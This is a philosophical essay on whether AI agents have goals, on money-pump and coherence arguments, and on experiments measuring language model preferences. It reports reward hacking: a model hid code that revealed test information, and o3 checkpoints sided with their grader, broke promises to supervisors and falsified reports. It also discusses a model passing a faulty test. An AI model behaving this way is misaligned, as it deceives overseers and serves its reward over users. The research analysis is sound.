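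Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, makes the defender's case with Britain's partly automated electricity control centre. The centre monitors millions of sensors to keep the transmission grid at 400 kilovolts. It also forecasts demand, and can call on a hydroelectric station in Wales when households are about to make their morning coffee. It depends on its own success, since its backup generators would eventually run out in a long blackout. But if the power failed, its transistors and copper wires would stay intact and it could start again when the power returned, whereas a bacterium's membrane and enzymes fall apart without the activity they make possible.

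Nave concludes that only systems like the bacterium can have their own existence as a goal. This is persuasive about the control centre, but an agent could have goals other than its own existence. The organism-centred premise follows only if all other goals derive from the goal of continuing to exist, and the case of the patient who refuses treatment makes this doubtful.

Her argument does set a good test for rival theories. If a system had a goal whenever it returned to a stable state, a pendulum would have the goal of hanging straight down, so anyone who says that the billing agent has goals must explain how it differs from a pendulum. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives the functionalist answer that a mental state depends on its causal role, not on what realises it. On this view, if something in the agent combines with the agent's information to produce suitable actions, as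 a desire does in a person, it is a desire. Hardware decay matters only if it changes that role.

### Problems that nobody has defined

Jaeger and colleagues claim that algorithms work only on problems that someone has already defined, which would be a separate reason to think that machines lack goals.

Heylighen explains why it is hard to work out what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could examine all of these, so an intelligent system must ignore nearly everything. He thinks language models have learned from human writing which continuations are worth considering, and have absorbed human values along with human knowledge.

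Evidence from 2026 supports him on this point. Agents now succeed at long software tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they need the problem laid out for them. They can also find possibilities that nobody intended to give them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests METR was going to use.

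The mathematical results are more impressive but less relevant. Heylighen notes that AI has recently had impressive results in proving and disproving conjectures, but mathematics is a well-defined domain, where rules determine what counts as a proof and a computer can check every step. Choosing which of countless steps to try still requires a sense of what is relevant, but nobody has to decide what counts as success.

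Software work lies somewhere in between, because tests can check much of it but customers' instructions are often vague. Heylighen cites early evidence from 2026 that agents did significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions. But the agents still had to choose what to investigate, even if they did it worse than humans, so the claim that algorithms handle only predefined problems is too strong as a claim about ability. Jaeger and colleagues can still maintain that the results don't matter to the agent, but whether they are right depends on where goals come from.

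### Goals from design

To compare theories of goals, suppose that the billing agent's developer trained it on thousands of repair jobs, rewarding it whenever its code passed a set of automatic tests. The company now gives it written instructions to make every customer's bill correct. One of the company's tests wrongly includes a discount that ended last year, so code can pass it only by undercharging some customers. The agent has seen both the price list and the test.

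On the organism-centred account, the agent has no goal of its own here, though the company does. On a design theory, an artefact's goal is whatever its makers or users intended it for. The company wants correct bills, and the developer used the tests only as a convenient way to produce an agent that does good work. On this theory, the agent's goal is correct bills, and it malfunctions if it passes the faulty test.

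This theory allows an artefact to fail at its goal, unlike a theory that infers the goal from whatever a system does. But makers and users can want different things. If the developer mainly wanted high scores on public coding tests, a defender of the theory has to choose between the developer's goal and the company's, or say that the agent has two goals.

A more serious problem is that designers can have clear intentions without producing anything in the agent that corresponds to them. Sekatskaya points out that engineers write the procedures that train a language model, but not the concepts and rules that the model ends up with. The model has to interpret its safety instructions rather than execute them like lines of code, and it might not follow them. So we can know what the billing agent is for without knowing what guides its behaviour.

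Written instructions could matter more directly, by serving as the agent's desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that in language agents that store their memories as sentences, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in memory beginning "You desire that". If the billing agent stores "You desire that every bill is correct", the goal is inside the agent as well as in the minds of its users. But many philosophers take a desire to be largely a disposition to act. If the agent reads the sentence and then passes the faulty test without mentioning the problem, the sentence isn't functioning as a desire.

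### Goals from training

Ruth Millikan's view that a heart's function comes from past selection suggests another source of goals. Training, like natural selection, preserves some features of a system because of their effects. Fred Dretske developed a version of this idea for learning, which Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets, and for Dretske this makes the pecking an action governed by thought.

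Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin grants Dretske the point but admits that it needs further defence.

But he thinks learning isn't enough. AlexNet, an influential program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It has internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when in those states, so it meets Dretske's conditions. But it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. In training, it received the right answer after each picture, and its own answer didn't affect which picture came next.

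Reinforcement learning is different because what the system does affects the situations it meets later. Butlin illustrates this with a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number that discounts later rewards.

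Suppose an agent has to read an error log, which gives no reward, before it can write a fix, which gives a reward of 10. Its estimates of future reward all start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error. After its first success, the estimate for writing the fix rises to 5. The next time it reads the log, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for reading the log rises to 2.25. The agent comes to read logs because reading them leads to a fix that is rewarded.

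Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs through a learning process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. Parts of a system can have functions, as the heart does, but a goal belongs to the whole system, because the whole system is what acts over a series of steps. The pendulum has no goal on this view because it has learned nothing. A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent either, since its predictions in training didn't affect what it had to predict next. The billing agent's later training on repair jobs is the right kind of learning process, so it is an agent. It remains one even if the developer stops the training, because its behaviour still results from that process.

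On this theory, the billing agent's goal is reward, which it got in training by passing tests. If it passes the faulty test, it meets its own standard but not the company's.

Identifying the goal with the reward may be too hasty, though. If none of the tests in training contained mistakes, correct code and passing code earned exactly the same reward, so the training history fits both the goal of writing correct code and the goal of passing the tests. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) includes among its dogmas the hypothesis that we can think of all goals as maximising a reward signal.

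The theory also has odd implications for copies. A developer could record everything the billing agent does and train a second system to imitate it, by giving it the right output for each input. The two systems might behave identically, but Butlin holds that only the original is an agent. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, assembled by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Both verdicts are hard to accept for someone who thinks that an agent's behaviour should show what it wants. On the organism-centred account, the replica would have goals immediately, because it would already need to breathe.

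### Goals from interpretation

Interpretationism makes that connection part of the definition. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a formulation by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The idea goes back to Dennett and Donald Davidson. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of someone buying a cup of coffee. Explaining the purchase through the biology of the person's cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that the person wants coffee, and would add too little accuracy to justify the complexity. By contrast, simple physics already predicts what a pendulum does, so attributing to it a desire to hang straight down would add nothing.

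According to interpretationism, we have to know how the billing agent behaves before we can assign it a goal. In ordinary repairs, an agent that wants correct bills would write the same code as one that wants to pass tests. If the agent passes the faulty test without reporting the mistake, and does the same in similar cases, its goal is to pass tests. If it calculates the right bills and reports the mistake, its goal is to make the bills correct. If trivial changes in wording make it switch between the two, neither goal predicts its behavior well, and it may have no definite goal of this kind.

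So an agent must be fairly coherent to have goals at all. Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models are coherent enough to have beliefs in this sense. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others that required a decision. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

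Some questions described the same decision in different words. In one, the rule was to act if the probability was above a third, in another, missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in another, a bet would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to act when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each round of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds of reasoning. If goals vary in the same way, two copies of the billing agent could have different goals after reasoning differently about the same problem. But Smolin and Wilder measured beliefs, and they mostly told the models what to care about.

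A machine's goals are harder to identify than an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal is trying to do, but that it is much less certain which drives, if any, a language model has. This suggests that a creature's needs could be excellent evidence about its goals without being what makes them goals.

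Some philosophers think that having a goal takes more than behaving as the goal would predict. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. On a view that requires both, the billing agent would have the goal of correct bills only if it also represented correct bills in the right way.

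### Measuring whose side a model takes

Training and interpretation theories both make it important to know what a model does when its reward conflicts with its users' wishes. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such conflicts to find out how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs.

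The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about what the grader and users prefer. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while another would learn the reverse. The documents had to cover both parties, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it for their sake. The researchers couldn't simply tell a model what the grader liked and watch what it did, because capable models often recognise this as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

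The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature $f$, such as double quotation marks:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the rate of $f$. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader ($G$) wants $f$ and the other party ($D$) doesn't, and the second is for the copy that believes the opposite. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. For coding style, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that rates already close to 0 or 100 per cent didn't hide an effect.

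To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

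They then applied the method to checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change. The trend was clear on short programming problems, but weaker and less consistent on more realistic exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

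The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time in the same two conditions, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents. A second task, which gave the models an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

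The late checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so its goal was closer to doing whatever the grader rewards than to finishing tasks or passing tests. If the billing agent had a similar goal, it would calculate bills correctly if it believed that the grader checked them against the price list, but it would have no reason to care about the bills if it had no beliefs about a grader.

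It also shows that not every goal is either assigned by someone or rooted in self-maintenance. The developers built the grader to produce useful behaviour, and did not ask the model to put the grader's approval above what the developers wanted. Heylighen's term "acquired preferences", which he contrasts with the inherent values of organisms, suits what models get from training. These preferences aren't simply the goals of the people who made or used the system, though a defender of the organism-centred account can still insist that they answer to an outside standard, because the grader supplies it.

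The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Showing that the trend holds generally would take another study.

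### Ends without a warrant

If the billing agent does have the goal of pleasing its grader, David Hume's view implies that this goal, like any other, needs no further reason to make it worth pursuing. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reason alone never moves us to act. Reason can show that a desire rests on a false belief or that we have chosen the wrong means, but it cannot condemn the desire itself. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

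If Hume is right, the bird's desire for food has no more rational backing than a desire to pass tests. The billing agent's lack of needs then doesn't leave its ends with less rational backing than the bird's, because needs don't provide such backing for anyone. The same standards for matching means to ends apply to both.

However, Hume's view doesn't settle whether the agent has any ends. He thought that action begins with a passion, and someone could accept everything he said about reason and still deny that a machine has passions. We would still need a theory of what the agent wants, based on training, interpretation or something else. On Hume's view, we also couldn't call the agent irrational for wanting to please the grader at the customers' expense, as long as it chose effective means.

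The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is about intelligence and does not address warrant. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Heylighen rejects this separation. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals, because animals learned to notice what mattered to their survival. A machine that valued only paperclips would have no basis for deciding what to ignore. It would have to consider every possible obstacle to its plans, including hurricanes, termites and software bugs, and then every way of dealing with each. He thinks language models avoid this problem only because they have learned human values along with human knowledge, and that for the same reason they would never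 propose making paperclips out of people.

This is a good argument against a machine that tries to calculate everything from one formula, but it works less well against one that has learned from experience what helps to make paperclips. A chess program also has to ignore almost all of the $10^{88}$ possible games, and it judges what is relevant only by what helps it win. Values absorbed from human writing may also not last. The o3 checkpoints had learned from human writing too, and the late checkpoint broke its promises at a high rate unless it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

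If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't infer an agent's goals from its skill. The billing agent could become a far better programmer without starting to care about customers or acquiring anything like an animal's drive to survive. We would still need experiments like the one on o3 to learn which goals training tends to produce.

The claim that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible also doesn't depend on a Humean view of reasons. Someone who believes that reasons come from what is valuable could accept the claim and still call the machine irrational for failing to respond to the strong reasons against what it is doing. A Humean could think that nobody will ever build such a machine and still find nothing irrational in its goal.

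## Must an agent with nothing to lose be consistent?

Even if Hume was right that no goal is irrational in itself, an agent's preferences might still be inconsistent with each other. The four axioms of expected utility theory set one standard of consistency, and the usual argument for obeying them is that an agent that doesn't can trade its way to a loss. It isn't obvious that this argument applies to an agent that can't starve or go bankrupt.

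### A pump for the billing agent

Suppose the billing agent can patch the faulty program (A), rewrite part of it (B) or replace it with a commercial product (C). It compares the options two at a time on speed, safety and clarity, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

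This sensible-looking method makes the agent prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the agent has a budget of computing time and plans to use the patch (A). A trader offers to supply the replacement (C) instead, in exchange for one minute of that time. The agent accepts because it prefers C to A by more than a minute's worth. It then gives up a second minute to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It now has the patch it started with and three fewer minutes.

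*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) divides the money pump argument into two steps, that an agent with intransitive preferences can be exploited and that being exploitable shows it is irrational. Philosophers have disputed both. Mongin also points out that the classic pump works only on cycles of strict preference. It doesn't work on an agent that ranks A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, which also violates transitivity.

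The obvious objection to the first step is that the agent could see what was coming and refuse the first trade. But an agent that looks ahead can still lose. Suppose the billing agent knows that it will receive three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay one minute and keep the patch.
2. Swap the patch for the rewrite, free of charge.
3. Swap the patch for the replacement, free of charge.

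The agent could keep the patch without losing any time by declining all three offers. But it reasons backwards from the last one. At the third offer, it would take the replacement, because it prefers that to the patch. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to the replacement, and it prefers the rewrite to that, so it would take the rewrite. This means that declining the first offer would lead to the rewrite. The agent prefers the patch with one minute less, so it accepts the first offer and loses the minute.

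Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a pump of this kind. Earlier pumps with foresight relied on the doubtful assumption that the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. They argue that a pump avoids this problem if, at every point, the agent would conclude by reasoning backwards that it should make a move that ends the trading.

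The agent could also escape the pump by deciding at the start to decline every offer, and sticking to that decision even when it would prefer to accept. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) concedes that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to whole plans. This argument does little to support the pump when the agent is a machine, because an engineer could make the billing agent resolute whether or not rationality requires it. A defender of the pump therefore has to show that being resolute is a mistake.

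Gustafsson does argue against resolute choice. A blog post called *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that his case depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose at any point depends only on what it can still get from there, not on what it planned or gave up earlier. Anyone who thinks a past decision can give an agent a reason to stick to it will reject this principle.

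The second step raises the problem of trades that never happen. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) requires only that in some possible situation an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free. The billing agent may never meet a trader who knows its preferences. This doesn't matter if the pump is a test that reveals a defect, just as a bridge can be unsafe before anyone drives a heavy lorry over it, but it matters a great deal if the complaint is that the agent will do badly.

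### What an agent has to care about

The pump also works only on an agent that values what it gives up. The billing agent values its time in the sense that time spent on pointless swaps can't go to correcting bills. It can value that time without needing it to stay alive. The swaps leave the agent less able to do what it is trying to do, even if only the company really loses anything, as someone who holds the organism-centred view could say.

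Another agent controls a sign and cares only about the colour the sign shows at midnight. It prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. A trader could take all the agent's money, but the agent doesn't care about money, so by its own standards it has lost nothing. The pump with foresight fails too, because it requires a slightly worse version of red that the agent still prefers to blue, and for this agent no version of red is worse than another.

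The sign agent does have a problem if all three colours are available at once, because whichever it chooses, it prefers another. This is a reason to avoid cycles that has nothing to do with loss. An agent has preferences partly to guide its choices, and a cycle sometimes makes that impossible. But this reason is weaker than the one from the pump argument, because if the agent only ever faces two colours at a time, it can always use its preferences to choose.

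If a program that picks colours with a random number generator replaced the sign agent, it might go from red to green to blue and back to red, paying each time. But it would have no preferences for these trades to frustrate, so calling it inconsistent would be a mistake. It also differs from an agent that is indifferent between all colours. Complete indifference satisfies all four axioms, since a utility function can give everything the same value.

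A money pump works only on an agent that has preferences and something it would rather not give up. A living thing always has something to lose, because it would die if it kept wasting energy, but an artificial agent does only if its goal makes some resource worth keeping.

### Options the agent cannot rank

Completeness, which requires an agent to rank every pair of options, is harder to defend with a pump. Suppose the billing agent prefers the patch (A) to the same patch with one minute less (A−). It can't rank the rewrite (B) against either of them, because the rewrite is safer but less clear and the agent has no way to weigh safety against clarity. The agent doesn't rank A and B as equal either, because it would then prefer B to A−.

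A trader could offer the agent B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but together they leave it with A− when it could have kept A. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already passed up. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps B.

The same rule would protect the agent with cyclic preferences, but only by making it act against one of them. Once it has swapped A for C, it must refuse B even though it prefers B to C, because B is worse than the A it gave up. The agent that can't rank B against A− can refuse the trade without acting against any preference, which is why gaps in an agent's preferences are harder to exploit than cycles.

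Gustafsson nevertheless defends completeness with a money pump, which again relies on decision-tree separability. Suppose two copies of the billing agent both hold B and are offered A−. The first gave up A to get B, while the second had B from the start. Under Thornley's rule, the first must refuse and the second may accept, though both face exactly the same options from here on. Separability requires them to treat the offer alike.

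This is a real disagreement about rationality, but the claim that an agent must have complete preferences or lose out still fails, because the rule works and a software agent can easily keep a record of what it has turned down. Designers may even want gaps in its preferences, for example to make it neutral about shutdown. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an advanced AI will behave, but he doesn't argue the point in detail.

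### Will advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Some writers use money pumps to predict how agents will behave. Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that we can describe well as maximising something, because agents with cyclic preferences pay for trades that return them to where they started, and so end up poorer. Bales sets out a simple version of this argument. On this version, agents who violate any of the four axioms can be money-pumped, and developers and market pressure will make advanced AI competent enough to avoid this. The AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument also assumes that knowing this would help us predict what the AI does.

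Bales rejects every part of this. First, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent violates this axiom because it considers losing all the company's records so terrible that no chance of it is small enough to ignore. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of losing them, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. This might be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk for its penny.

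His more interesting argument is that a competent AI might have good reason to remain exploitable. Immunity helps only if someone knows the AI's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could usually cheat the AI in other ways, for example by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and with three directors this can produce the same cycle that the billing agent got from speed, safety and clarity. Boards continue to vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the danger is small or the method has other advantages.

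Immunity also has drawbacks. Checking every possible choice for consistency takes an impractical amount of computing, and developers could put the same effort into making the AI better at something else. Bales adds a subtler one for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the billing agent removes the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. But the original agent prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor is spending resources to make things worse.

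Bales thinks the drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits, though he has no way of measuring either. He still expects some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations that an AI often faces and in which someone is likely to exploit it. An AI that spends all day trading with strangers might become very consistent about prices but remain inconsistent about everything else.

The remaining premise fails for a different reason. An agent might start with an apple, pay a penny to swap it for a banana, pay another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pay a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but it may have valued a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time. More generally, any agent counts as a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to its exact course of action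 and 0 to everything else.

We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility until we limit what its utility function can contain. Without such limits, the norm of maximising expected utility doesn't rule anything out either. It rules out the billing agent's three wasted minutes only if we have independent reason to think that the agent wants correct bills and doesn't simply enjoy trading. Bales concludes that finding out what goals an AI has may be more useful than establishing that it has a utility function.

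### Credences that add up to more than 1

Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Suppose a forecaster has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. The laws of probability require these numbers to add up to 1.

One argument for obeying the laws of probability resembles a money pump. If the forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, it should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

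The other argument leaves out money and measures how far the credences are from the truth. If it rains, the ideal credences are 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Adding the squares of the two errors gives

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$$

The total is also 0.52 if it stays dry. With credences of 0.5 each, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The forecaster can therefore know, without checking the weather, that another pair of credences is more accurate than its own.

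This works for any pair that doesn't add up to 1. If the sum of the credences exceeds 1 by $e$, subtracting $e/2$ from each reduces the total squared error by $e^2/2$, whether or not it rains. Here $e$ is 0.2, so the error falls by 0.02. If the sum is less than 1, $e$ is negative and the same formula raises both credences.

The result depends on squaring the errors. If we add up their sizes instead, the forecaster scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and credences of 0.5 each also score 1, so there is no improvement. Defenders of the accuracy argument have a good reason to reject this simpler measure, because someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain would expect to do best on it by claiming to be certain. With squared errors, that person would expect to do best by reporting 0.6.

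Like the money pump, the Dutch book works only if the forecaster cares about money, or whatever else it is betting with, and is willing to bet at prices that match its credences. A defender can reply that the bets only illustrate a deeper mistake, valuing the two tickets at $1.20 when together they pay $1. But a forecaster that values nothing doesn't make this mistake either. The accuracy argument still applies to it, because its credences are further from the truth than they have to be, even if it never acts on them.

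However, on an instrumental account of the norms of belief, a forecaster with nothing at stake needn't mind being less accurate. On this view, we should follow the evidence because true beliefs help us get what we want, and the billing agent should have accurate beliefs about the price list because it can't correct the bills without them.

This account has trouble with beliefs that don't matter to anyone's goals, just as the organism-centred account has trouble with beliefs that don't affect survival. Suppose the billing agent reads a reliable notice in the company's files that the office kitchen will be painted green. The agent would be mistaken to conclude that the kitchen will be painted blue, though nothing it is trying to do depends on the colour. An instrumentalist can reply that accurate beliefs tend to serve an agent's goals in the long run, but that doesn't explain what is wrong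 with the belief if the agent is about to finish its only job.

If beliefs should be accurate regardless of what anyone wants, the mistake about the kitchen is easy to explain. It is harder to explain why this standard applies to a system that has no interest in the truth. One answer is that a state not held to this standard wouldn't be a belief, but something more like a guess or a daydream. On this view, the accuracy argument applies to any machine that has beliefs, whether or not it has needs, though someone could still deny that a particular machine has beliefs.

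Language models complicate this, because their first stage of training does reward a kind of accuracy. Levine describes this training as reducing average surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next piece of text. The network's final calculation makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, but the probabilities a model states in its answers about the world don't have to. A model could put the chance of rain at 60 per cent in one conversation and the chance of no rain at 60 per cent in another, and both answers might be reasonable predictions of what a person would write.

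Real reasoners also can't make all their beliefs consistent at once. Levine presents a standard called logical induction, for a reasoner that is still working out which mathematical statements are true. The reasoner gives each statement a price, as if it were a share that pays out if the statement is proved. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits at these prices. This is less strict than the Dutch book test, since it tolerates inconsistencies that nobody can exploit for long. The traders are imaginary, so the reasoner doesn't have to own or want anything.

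### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models actually are. The most influential study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order of the outcomes swapped and combined the answers.

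They then looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. If a model decided every comparison by tossing a coin, a quarter of these sets would be cyclic. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent were. They also fitted a utility function in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

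where $\Phi$ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average give a probability of one half. The function predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems that become more coherent as the models grow.

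A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which included answering Quora questions and starting on professional assignments. Preference cycles were again rarer in more capable models. Several models strongly tended to pick an option because of its position on the page, and the researchers removed this effect from the preference scores. The models also tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Models have no muscles to tire, so a need for rest doesn't explain this preference.

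Other tests have found much less coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* set, compiling a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Every version was compared with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as it improves. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences met this condition.

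The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure, and most sequences did rise overall. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, but they had trouble keeping to that ranking when they compared each version with something else.

Ajayi and colleagues also question whether larger models are more coherent. Without reasoning first, the full-sized GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 per cent. Reasoning first raised these figures to 59 and 74 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from about 80 to 71 per cent.

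Combining answers can make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of examples per model. The model's choices followed a single ranking at least half the time for every pair in 36 of the 60 sets, but followed one at least 90 per cent of the time in only 8. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's choices across all its sets, four of the five models seemed to have a single consistent ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

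*Utility Engineering* also averaged over the order of the options, so its low rate of cycles may partly reflect the averaging. On the other hand, Wasson and colleagues read each model's choice from the probabilities of its first word, before it could reason. The results may differ for an agent that deliberates, as the billing agent would.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models and found that random variation around one ranking can't account for the cycles in the models' choices. One model, asked who should die in a car accident, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that different ones determine its answer on different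 occasions. This resembles the company board, where each director can be consistent while the board's votes form a cycle.

Several rankings often predicted the choices better than one did. But multiple rankings can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because for some models the method selected a single ranking even though the earlier test had found inconsistencies that no single ranking could explain. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings, and only 13 of their 60 sets did.

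Chawla and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in factual questions, such as which of two American cities has more people. If a model answers that one city is larger than a second, the second larger than a third, and the third larger than the first, at least one answer is false. This inconsistency is a failure of accuracy even if nothing depends on the answers, and it can't be a harmless sign of several reasonable points of view.

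The forced choices in these experiments may create some of the inconsistency. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational, since she may choose differently next time. They were writing about the people whose choices train AI systems, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" is in the same position. Its apparently cyclic preferences may really be gaps, pairs of options it can't compare, which are much harder to exploit than cycles.

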